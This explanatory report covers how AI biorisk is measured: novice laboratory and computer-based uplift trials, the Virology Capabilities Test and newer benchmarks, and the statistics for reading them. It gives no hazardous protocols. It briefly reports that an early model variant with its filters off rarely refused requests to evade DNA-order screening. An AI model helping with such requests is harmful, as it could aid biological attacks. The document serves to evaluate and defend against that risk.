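# Novice Laboratory Uplift Trials as a Warning of AI-Enabled Biological Misuse

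## What a novice uplift trial measures and what it is meant to warn of

A novice uplift trial tests whether AI help makes people with little or no hands-on laboratory experience more likely to succeed at biology tasks. Researchers split volunteers into two groups that attempt the same tasks. The LLM arm can use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and the internet, while the internet arm can use only the internet. The researchers then compare how many people in each arm succeed. The tasks are harmless, but they draw on some of the skills someone would need to produce a dangerous virus, which is why researchers run the trials.

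Studies differ in what they mean by "novice" and "uplift". Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, accepted only people who had never worked in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle living cells, DNA and liquids. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses "uplift" for any rise in human performance that comes from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute associates it with bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another. A narrow sense fits these trials best,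 in which uplift is the gain in a person's success at a task from AI help, beyond what the internet alone allows.

### Why skill has seemed to be the limit

Many analysts of biological weapons have held that written instructions are not enough to make one. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or demonstration and find hard to pass on in writing. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, distinguish several kinds. Some of it could be written down but hasn't been, some is manual skill that a learner gets only by repetition, and some belongs to teams whose members each know a different part of the job.

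Synthetic biology aims to make living things as predictable to engineer as machines, raising fears that almost anyone would seemingly be able to do it without much hands-on skill. Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, two political scientists, wrote in 2009 that the field's agenda included "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues thought such fears mistook the field's ambition for what it had achieved. Standard parts have made aircraft easier to build, but members of the public still don't build airliners. Undergraduate teams in iGEM, an annual competition to engineer biological systems, relied heavily on senior faculty. One student who had hoped to gain some laboratory experience gave up after a few weeks because the project left no time to learn the basics.

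The most frequently cited historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also ran a biological programme, which had millions of dollars and a head who had done doctoral studies in virology. As far as anyone can tell, that programme harmed nobody. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." But the case is weaker evidence of a skill barrier than its popularity suggests. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, agrees that the cult lacked the tacit knowledge it needed, but blames its failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the work, and warns that a later group may be less inept. Some scientists also doubt that the barrier is high. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak,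 in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), argue that a beginner can learn the basic manual skills in weeks.

Lack of skill cannot fully explain why biological attacks are extremely rare. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Most people who could carry out an attack don't want to, and the few who might want to seldom have the training. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will give those few the ability they lack. The more people are capable of an attack, the more are likely to attempt one. Suppose that one person in ten million would attempt an attack if able. The expected number of attackers would be 0.1 among a million trained biologists, but 100 among a billion people with a sufficiently helpful model. This calculation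 assumes that motive is equally common in both populations and that lack of skill is the only obstacle. Both assumptions are doubtful and the figures are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

A novice trial should detect a new stage in which untrained people with AI help can do laboratory work that used to require training. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe something close to this as "real uplift", which occurs once an AI system has enabled an inexperienced person to perform a complex technical task competently. The new stage depends on the level of ability novices reach, so AI help that only slightly improves a beginner's very poor performance counts as uplift but does not bring the stage about.

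### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about this stage comes in grades, which one can picture as the rungs of a ladder.

At the bottom, a model answers biology questions by itself, in computer-based (in silico) tasks with no physical experiment. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Hong trial, recounts in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But these tests involve no novice, because an expert has written the question, chosen the technical terms and included the details that matter. A beginner with a failed experiment has to do all of that alone and, as Hong and colleagues note, may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Low scores used to be more useful than high ones, since a company could cite a model that did worse than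 experts as a reason to think the danger was still some way off. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, which removes that reassurance but does not establish that the danger is close.

At the next level of testing, a novice answers the questions with a model's help, so the results also reflect the novice's clumsy prompts and misplaced trust. In a 2026 trial that Scale AI ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers, novices with LLMs did better than novices with internet search, and on several tests better than trained experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group. The test still ends when the participant submits an answer, so it doesn't measure whether they can keep a culture sterile or work out which of a dozen steps went wrong three days earlier. Romero-Severson and colleagues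 consider the gap between describing dangerous work and carrying it out to be large, especially for people without the relevant expertise.

The next stage is the bench trial, in which a novice with a model has to make something work in a real laboratory. The results were different at this stage. In the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, at the research organisation Active Site, 5.2% of the LLM arm and 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Some conditions of a bench trial make the work easier than it would be outside, and others make it harder. The organisers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, split the workflow into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so even a participant who completed every task would not have shown an ability to set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. However,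 the participants had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks outside their sessions and could not ask another person for help. Someone outside a trial could take a year or enrol in a course.

A complete real-world bioweapons project would provide conclusive evidence, but too late to serve as a warning, and no one can study such a project by experiment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who test AI help with weapons development risk breaking national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they use harmless proxy tasks, and much of the remaining evidence is classified. A full project would also include steps that hardly any test covers. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood than the laboratory side.

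### How a trial separates AI help from luck and talent

Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without AI. If they instead compared people who already use AI with people who don't, they would learn little, because keen and clever people might be both quicker to adopt AI and better in the laboratory. With random assignment, the two arms differ in talent, patience and prior knowledge only by chance, and those differences are likely to be smaller in larger trials.

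The internet arm is the control arm, which supplies the success rate that novices reach without AI. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes two ways AI can enter this arm: search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and participants can open a chatbot at home. Hong and colleagues blocked LLM tools, including AI search summaries, on the study's devices and network. If AI help still leaks into the control arm, the arms become more alike and the trial tends to understate the uplift. As AI spreads through the ordinary web, an AI-free internet also stops matching anybody's real situation, so the control arm comes to represent the recent past instead of current conditions.

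Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm, so that their expectations don't affect the outcome. Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, but the people who judge the results need not. In the Active Site trial, couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the two arms together before anyone assessed them. Pre-registration means publishing in advance which outcome will count as the main one, so that researchers can't choose it after seeing the results. Researchers who measure several tasks in several subgroups will probably find a favourable difference somewhere, because on average one in twenty comparisons will pass the usual test for significance even if AI has no effect. Hong and colleagues named completion of the core sequence as their main outcome.

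An invented trial shows what the numbers mean. Put 100 people in each arm, and let 10 succeed in the internet arm and 20 in the LLM arm. The risk ratio is the success rate in the LLM arm divided by the success rate in the internet arm, so 20% / 10% = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. (The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness; the "risk" here is that of succeeding.)

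Another 200 people would have given a somewhat different ratio, and the 95% confidence interval expresses how different. Researchers construct it so that, over many repetitions of the trial, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. The usual formula works on the logarithm of the ratio:

ln 2 ± 1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100)

Converted back, the interval runs from 0.99 to 4.05. The data are compatible with AI help that quadruples success and, just barely, with AI help that does nothing. Other standard methods would make this result narrowly statistically significant, which is a good reason not to treat the significance threshold as a strict divide.

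Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Suppose AI help doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. With 100 people in each arm, the trial has only about an even chance of a statistically significant result. A result is significant here if luck alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. An 80% chance would require about 200 people in each arm. If the true rates are 1% and 2%, also a doubling, it would require about 2,300 in each arm. The Active Site trial, the largest of its kind, had 153 participants in all. When nearly everyone fails a hard task, "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial had too few participants to detect one.

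### Why the absolute rates matter

A risk ratio of 2 can mean that the success rate rose from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Among 1,000 people who try, the smaller rise adds 10 successes and the larger adds 400. Only the larger rise looks like the new stage, though even ten more people with an ability that could cause mass harm would matter.

The ratio is also misleading when most of the internet arm succeeds. If 80% succeed, AI help cannot push the ratio above 1.25, and a modest figure would hide the more important finding that novices could already do the work. If nobody in the internet arm succeeds, the ratio cannot be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. This could happen in practice, since Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or no control participants can complete, to leave room for any AI effect to be detected. Trials that use such tasks have to rely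 on the difference in percentage points instead. Righetti uses that measure too, offering a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. Righetti also counts a baseline for unaided novices, on which experts had disagreed widely, among the main things the Active Site trial supplied.

### What makes a good marker

A marker is an observable result that people treat as a sign that a new stage of risk has begun or is near. To be worth acting on, it has to respond to the right change and appear while there is still time to act, and it should seldom give a false alarm or miss a real change in risk.

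A bench trial has a clear advantage over a written test because it measures laboratory success directly. But that success depends on the model's knowledge, how well participants draw it out (elicitation), and their manual skill. When novices fail, the cause matters a great deal for what comes next. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found frequent wrong advice in the transcripts of the Active Site trial (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). A newer model might remove that obstacle within months, whereas manual skill would presumably improve more slowly.

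Reducing false alarms makes a trial more likely to miss real changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05. In the invented trial above, the stricter threshold cuts the chance of detecting a real doubling from about one in two to about one in five. That loss is reasonable for keeping errors out of the scientific literature, but much harder to defend when the trial serves as an alarm, because missing a real change could do more harm than a false alarm. Simplified tasks, by contrast, may set off the alarm early, because untrained people may succeed at them well before they could manage a whole project.

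The value of a warning also depends on its lead time, the months between the day the warning becomes known and the day the ability is widely available without effective safeguards. Participants in the Active Site trial finished in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. According to METR, AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way. Lead time can therefore be negative, if a model good enough to give novices the ability is already publicly available when the results that would have revealed this are published. Righetti advises AI companies to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows the need for them, since recent safeguards probably took teams of engineers months to build.

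## The Virology Capabilities Test and newer tests of laboratory judgement

A model can take a written test within days, so computer-based tests can give a warning long before a laboratory trial could. SecureBio gained access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

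The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio published in April 2025, is the best known of these written tests. The major AI companies share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks model scores, therefore treats it as closer to an agreed standard than any alternative.

### How the virology test works

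The VCT has 322 questions about practical work in a virology laboratory, mainly troubleshooting. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench, the questions were peer-reviewed by experts and cover knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work but hard to find online. SecureBio chose methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and left out general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. A high score is therefore evidence of skill at troubleshooting virology experiments, but only indirect evidence of an ability to help with a weapon.

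SecureBio says that the test covers tacit knowledge. A written exam can cover one of the kinds that Jefferson and colleagues distinguish, the knowledge that people could write down but haven't. For example, a question can test whether someone knows that a certain appearance in a dish usually means a certain mistake, but not whether they have the steady hands to avoid making it.

The questions are multiple-response. Each comes with several possible answers, any number of which may be right, and the model has to select all the correct ones to score. This is much harsher than ordinary multiple choice. Suppose that a question offers five statements and that a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of getting the whole question right is

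0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

or 22%. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would score 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A moderate advantage on single statements thus becomes a very large one on the test. (The five statements are invented for the example, and real errors are seldom independent: a virologist who misreads the problem will probably get several statements wrong at once.)

### Why experts averaged only 22%

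SecureBio had about three dozen leading virologists take the parts of the test that matched their specialties. They averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). The scoring rule explains a good part of this low figure, which doesn't mean that virologists give good advice only one time in five.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the rest. When a web search won't turn up an answer, the people who know it have mostly learned it from their own failed experiments, and a colleague in the same specialty may never have had that failure. Images don't seem to be the main difficulty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection's report on its open-weight model Beam, gives the experts' average on the text-only questions as 21.1%.

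When most specialists get a question wrong, the official answer is open to doubt. Peer review gives some assurance that it is right, and so does the performance of groups. Hindustan Times describes recent models, which score 55% to 61%, as on a par with teams of top virologists. If teams do that much better than individuals, much of the knowledge exists among virologists but is spread across many people. Some of the gap between the teams' scores and 100% may be honest disagreement with the answer key, in which case nobody should expect a perfect score from a person or a model.

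"Better than the experts" therefore means better than one virologist working alone on awkward problems, whereas virologists in a real laboratory can ask their colleagues. A lone amateur has no such colleagues, so a model that performs like a team of specialists would help considerably if its advice worked in practice.

### Scores since 2025

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the three dozen experts on the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2025, so about two experts scored higher. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* evaluated 27 models on eight tests. It found that the best score on the Virology Capabilities Test's text-only questions had more than quadrupled within three years, and that o3 scored twice as high as the virologists.

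Later models have scored higher. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. It beat every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. The range of 55% to 61% in Hindustan Times dates from a month later, but the article does not name the models or describe the test conditions, so the range may reflect a different subset of questions or a different set-up as much as any progress during that month. The same article gives a score of 28% for novices who had a model's help, far below the scores of the models alone.

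SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, published in December 2026, covers all of SecureBio's biology tests and reports "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change".

Small differences between these scores mean little. SecureBio gives the GPT-5.5 result as 52.0% ± 0.3%, after at least ten runs of the test. A margin that narrow can only reflect variation between runs. If one treats the 322 questions as a sample of all the problems a virologist might face, the standard error is closer to three percentage points:

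√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 0.028

A comparison of two models on the same questions can be more precise than this, but a gap of two or three points still does not show that one model knows more virology.

Test conditions can change a score by at least as much. In October 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's result on World Class Bio, another SecureBio test, from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original run had allowed web search, while the comparison models' runs had not, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

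Refusals matter far more. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved biology laboratories. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no further training, but differs in what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge about biological risk, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%, 15 points higher. The lower score greatly understates the model's knowledge, which matters because people sometimes get round refusals.

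GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the VCT, so refusals did not distort its score. But Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a companion test on human pathogens, so its high score on the rest comes from a small and probably unrepresentative set of questions. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the knowledge that safety training may be hiding.

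### What a test that models already beat is still good for

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The VCT isn't saturated, since even a score of 61% leaves plenty of room for improvement. But comparing the best models with experts no longer shows how much they are improving, because a model that has beaten every expert stays at the 100th percentile however much better it gets.

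SecureBio has written a harder test, World Class Bio, with 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of people in the world possess. The questions are open-ended, and graders check each response against a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and beat all the experts except one, who had answered only two questions in the relevant field. Within a few months of the test's use on these models, they had almost no experts left to outscore on this test too, which suggests that making knowledge questions harder keeps such comparisons useful only briefly.

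An invented case puts numbers on how much more informative a low score is than a high one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could bring novices up to real competence in the laboratory. Assume that a model with this ability would beat the experts on the VCT 95% of the time, and that a model without it would beat them 80% of the time, since nearly all strong models now do. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives

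(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.10

so the evaluator's estimate falls from 30% to about 10%. If the model passes, the same calculation gives 34%. A failure would still be very reassuring, but the expected pass hardly changes the estimate.

After tests that included virology questions with images, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help towards a weapon, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeds the company's thresholds for high capability on three of four tests when refusals count as correct. The accompanying document describes the tests as measures of specific abilities, not as a full examination of the capacity to cause biological harm, according to Infobae.

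Passing the VCT also doesn't show that the danger is already present, since access to capable models made no detectable difference to success on the core sequence in the Active Site trial. The test can still help rule out the danger in weaker models, including small and open-weight ones. The date when an open-weight model passes the expert score is worth knowing because its developer can't withdraw it after release. A sudden drop in scores could mean that a developer had removed knowledge from the training data or that a model had begun to refuse.

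Familiar tests can also reveal weak safeguards. The most important finding in SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra was that an early variant, tested with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to evade the screening of DNA orders, although earlier models had often refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The variants with full production safeguards had always refused.

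### Tests built from laboratory records

Harder questions wouldn't fix the VCT's other limitation, which is that an expert has already picked out the details that matter. The test also lists the correct answers among the wrong ones, whereas a scientist whose experiment fails has no list of options. In *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 tasks that experts wrote for OpenAI, Liu, Ho and colleagues make a related criticism of most biology benchmarks. They consider the questions narrow and purely about knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. Several tests from 2026 go further and start from the material that laboratories produce.

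OpenAI published BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026. It has 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through several steps by itself) must interpret raw experimental data. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, benchmarks based on figures from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work. This is a good point, because scientists choose figures for publication that show something clearly, so a model that reads published figures well has had practice on the easiest examples. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

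*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is smaller and has harder tasks. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions.) Its 20 tasks were built at the company Gamow Labs from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each task starts from a point in the records where a laboratory made a decision. The agent gets everything that existed at that point except the laboratory's own interpretation and choice, and must commit to a next step. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task, based on the laboratory's decision. Biologists reviewed every task, and the company reworked those that a model had passed too easily.

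Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied, meeting 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35. Grok 4.7 scored 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.4%. All five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria. Pass rates varied considerably depending on what a criterion required.

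| What the criterion required | Criteria passed | Criteria that no agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Quantify or read out a result | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The best agent passed 9% of the criteria on experimental design in general.

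Reilly and colleagues then asked whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it. They took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had but didn't give the answer. The model then made the right decision in all five. Its overall score rose from 20% to 75% on one task, but only from 35% to 40% on another. They conclude that the models know enough biology to work beside experts but can't yet design experiments independently.

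The figures have several limitations. There are only twenty tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%. The company made the tasks harder wherever a model did well, which lowers the scores by design. The criteria follow one laboratory's choices, and other choices may sometimes have been just as sensible. The announcement gives no score for human biologists, so it's unclear how far below an expert's score 40.8% would be. Gamow Labs is also looking for partners to supply with this kind of data, so it benefits if the gap looks large. The hint experiment had one run per task, with no comparison in which the model tried again without a hint or received an irrelevant one.

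Even so, the hint experiment is relevant to novices. Whoever wrote the hints knew which piece of evidence mattered. An expert working with the model could often supply such a hint from experience, but a novice usually couldn't, because knowing where to look is much of what a novice lacks. If the result holds up on more tasks, the same model would help a trained biologist more than a beginner, and a test of the model alone would not show the difference.

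The low LabBench scores do not, however, provide the reassurance that the VCT no longer provides. LabBench tasks come from original research, where nobody knows the answer in advance and most of the work is choosing the next experiment. Someone repeating an established procedure has fewer such choices to make and mainly needs to recognise whether a step has worked and, if it hasn't, what to change. BioBasicsBench comes closer to testing whether a model can help recognise that a step has worked, and the VCT comes closer to testing whether it can help fix one that hasn't. A model could therefore remain poor at planning research and still greatly help a beginner follow a known method.

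Other developers are trying different ways around the limits of written questions. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes BenchBench-Protocol, which the software company Benchling built from thousands of real experiments to test whether models can troubleshoot and improve laboratory procedures. OpenAI has an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, based on 21 unpublished experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Because the results are private, they can't have been in the model's training data, which is hard to rule out for any test built from public material. With only 21 results, however, a few lucky guesses could change the score noticeably.

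*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the system card also covers a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own. The test uses harmless stand-in organisms and is entirely simulated. It is closer to laboratory work than any list of questions, but it leaves out human errors such as slips from unsteady hands or mislabelled tubes.

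## The 2026 trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks

Tests such as the VCT and LabBench have no human user. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, added one. They gave hard biology tasks to beginners and compared the answers people reached with LLMs to the answers people reached with the internet alone. Scale AI ran the trial with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and UC Berkeley, and the paper appeared in February 2026. ("Dual-use" refers to knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.)

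### Who took part

The trial defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants to report their own backgrounds. The limit was loose enough to include a participant who mentioned drawing on past wet-lab work in their notes from a task done without AI.

The 57 participants formed two groups, which did different tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without LLMs from one task to the next, so both arms for the written questions consist of answers from the same ten people. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. They did the coding tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one arm.

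Participants in the LLM arm could use several models and compare their replies, as someone outside a trial could. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through, after its release, but only 11% of participants used it. About a third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. The internet arm used ordinary search with AI summaries switched off.

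### Results on the eight task sets

Four of the task sets had already been used to test models alone: the VCT, its companion on human pathogens (the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test), World Class Bio and the older LAB-Bench. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers basic laboratory techniques. The trial also used some biology-related questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard questions. ABC-Bench consists of three coding tasks, one of which is to program a laboratory robot. Long-Form Virology is a single six-part design task that participants had up to 13 hours to complete.

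Every 30 minutes participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last check. A dash in the table means that the paper doesn't give an exact figure or doesn't make that comparison.

| Task set | Tasks | Time limit per task | Internet arm | LLM arm | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
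| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 hours | lower | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 hours | lower | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 4 hours | lower | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
| World Class Bio | 20 | 6 hours | lower | higher | – | – |
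| ABC-Bench (DNA-fragment task) | 1 of 3 | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The LLM arm did better on seven of the eight sets. Its scores also rose during the session on most of them, while the internet arm's scores hardly changed. The gap was largest on the DNA-fragment task in ABC-Bench. The LLM arm also did clearly better on the robot task, but nobody in either arm scored on the benchmark's third task.

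Long-Form Virology is the exception, and it deserves more weight than one result in eight because it is the longest task and the most like a project. The researchers gave everyone the main scientific paper on which the task is based. People without AI scored slightly higher than people with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, because participants had the paper, they mostly needed to read rather than search for information. If they are right, much of the models' value in the other tasks came from finding and sorting information, and someone who already has the right document would gain much less from a model.

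The evidence for this is thin, however. The study plan allowed for only 15 participants on the task. The instructions also left out a section worth three of the ten grading criteria in the final part, so the researchers had to score participants on the other seven. Results also varied by part, with the LLM arm doing better on part four and the internet arm on parts two, three and five.

### What "four times as accurate" means

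Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and their other figures suggest that 4.16 is an odds ratio too. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% in the internet arm and a little over 17% in the LLM arm. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives

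0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.219

0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 0.18

or 18%, which fits. Accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times. The same conversion turns the confidence interval into an accuracy somewhere between 12% and 27%. The two kinds of ratio are fairly close here only because success was rare. If half of the internet arm's answers had been right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise from 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate.

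All-or-nothing scoring on three of the task sets, including the VCT, helps explain why success was rare. Someone who guesses on a question with five statements will be right one time in 32, or about 3%. The internet arm's 5.1% on the VCT is barely better than guessing.

Suppose that every VCT question had five statements and that people judged each one independently. The scores of the two arms would then correspond to these success rates on single statements:

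0.051^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

0.277^(1/5) ≈ 0.77

The same help from an LLM looks like a fivefold improvement under all-or-nothing scoring of whole questions and a 1.4-fold improvement on single statements. The fivefold figure is the better guide for work that one mistake would ruin, and the 1.4-fold figure is better when people can notice a mistake and try again. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the advantage but doesn't fully explain it, because the LLM arm also led at every check on a partial-credit measure that Zhang and colleagues used.

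Low success rates also make the ratio for a single task set sensitive to a few answers. The study plan lists 60 VCT questions with two participants for each. If that means one answer per question in each arm, the internet arm got about 3 questions right and the LLM arm about 17. Two more correct answers in the internet arm would have cut the ratio from 5.4 to 3.3. The gain of 23 percentage points is less sensitive to such changes. Even with several of the best models of the time and up to an hour and a half per question, novices got almost three in four questions wrong.

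### How close the novices came to experts

Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four task sets that the experts had answered without AI. They led by about 5 points on the VCT and 10 on the human pathogen test. The experts led by 7 points on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers the techniques a beginner in a laboratory would need first.

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90, so the experts might well have scored higher with an hour more. The extra time can't explain why the LLM arm did so much better than the internet arm, because both had the same time limit.

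The margins are also small for so few questions. With 60 answers, the standard error of the LLM arm's VCT score is

√(0.277 × 0.723 / 60) ≈ 0.058

or about six points, which is as large as the lead over the experts. It would be safer to say that the novices drew roughly level with specialists who were working quickly and alone. That is still a striking result for people with degrees in film and English, and nothing similar happened when the same people had only a search engine.

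### Why novices did worse than the models they were using

Hindustan Times compares the novices' 28% on the VCT with the 55% to 61% that recent models score alone. But the novices used models from the first half of 2025, whereas the 55% to 61% range is for the models of May 2026.

The fairest available comparison is with o3, which the novices could use. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% by itself. That makes the gap about 16 points, rather than the 27 to 33 that the newspaper's figures imply, so roughly half of the apparent gap comes from a year of progress in the models. This comparison is still approximate, because o3 answered all 322 questions on the test and the novices saw 60 of them.

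Models alone also outscored assisted novices on other task sets, by 24 points on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 18 points on LAB-Bench. On the human pathogen test, the assisted novices matched the average model. Refusals rarely hindered the novices, but they lowered the models' standalone scores on at least one task set, so those scores understate what the models could do.

Assisted novices beat the best model only on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions, but the evidence is weak. A score of 27.8% on 18 questions is five right answers, and some participants had found the exam's questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

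The gap is odd at first sight. Anyone could have pasted each question into o3 and copied the reply, and would have scored about 44% on the VCT with almost no effort. The participants clearly leaned on the models. In the notes that they wrote after each task, 80.5% mentioned asking a model directly for an answer at least once, and their responses had more of the step-by-step lists typical of AI writing. But 83.1% also mentioned checking what a model had told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe. (These percentages fit a total of 77, although only 57 people took part, so the researchers probably counted some people once for each task set. An LLM, which didn't know who was in which arm, did the coding.)

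A simple model gives an idea of how much they passed on. Suppose that a participant submits o3's answer in a share *q* of cases, and otherwise submits an answer no better than the internet arm's. Then

0.438*q* + 0.051(1 − *q*) = 0.277

which gives *q* ≈ 0.58. The novices scored as if they had copied o3 a little more than half of the time and thrown its answer away in the rest. The true share is probably higher, since much of their use was of other models, some of which may have been worse at virology.

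Some of the loss came from mistakes in prompting. One participant on the VCT got different answers from Claude and Gemini, and suspected that Claude had answered as if only one option could be right. Another, on Humanity's Last Exam, noticed that a model was looking for the best answer when the task was to find all the correct ones. The researchers tested the models with a standard format that asked for every correct statement. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a participant who forgot to include that instruction could get no credit for the question.

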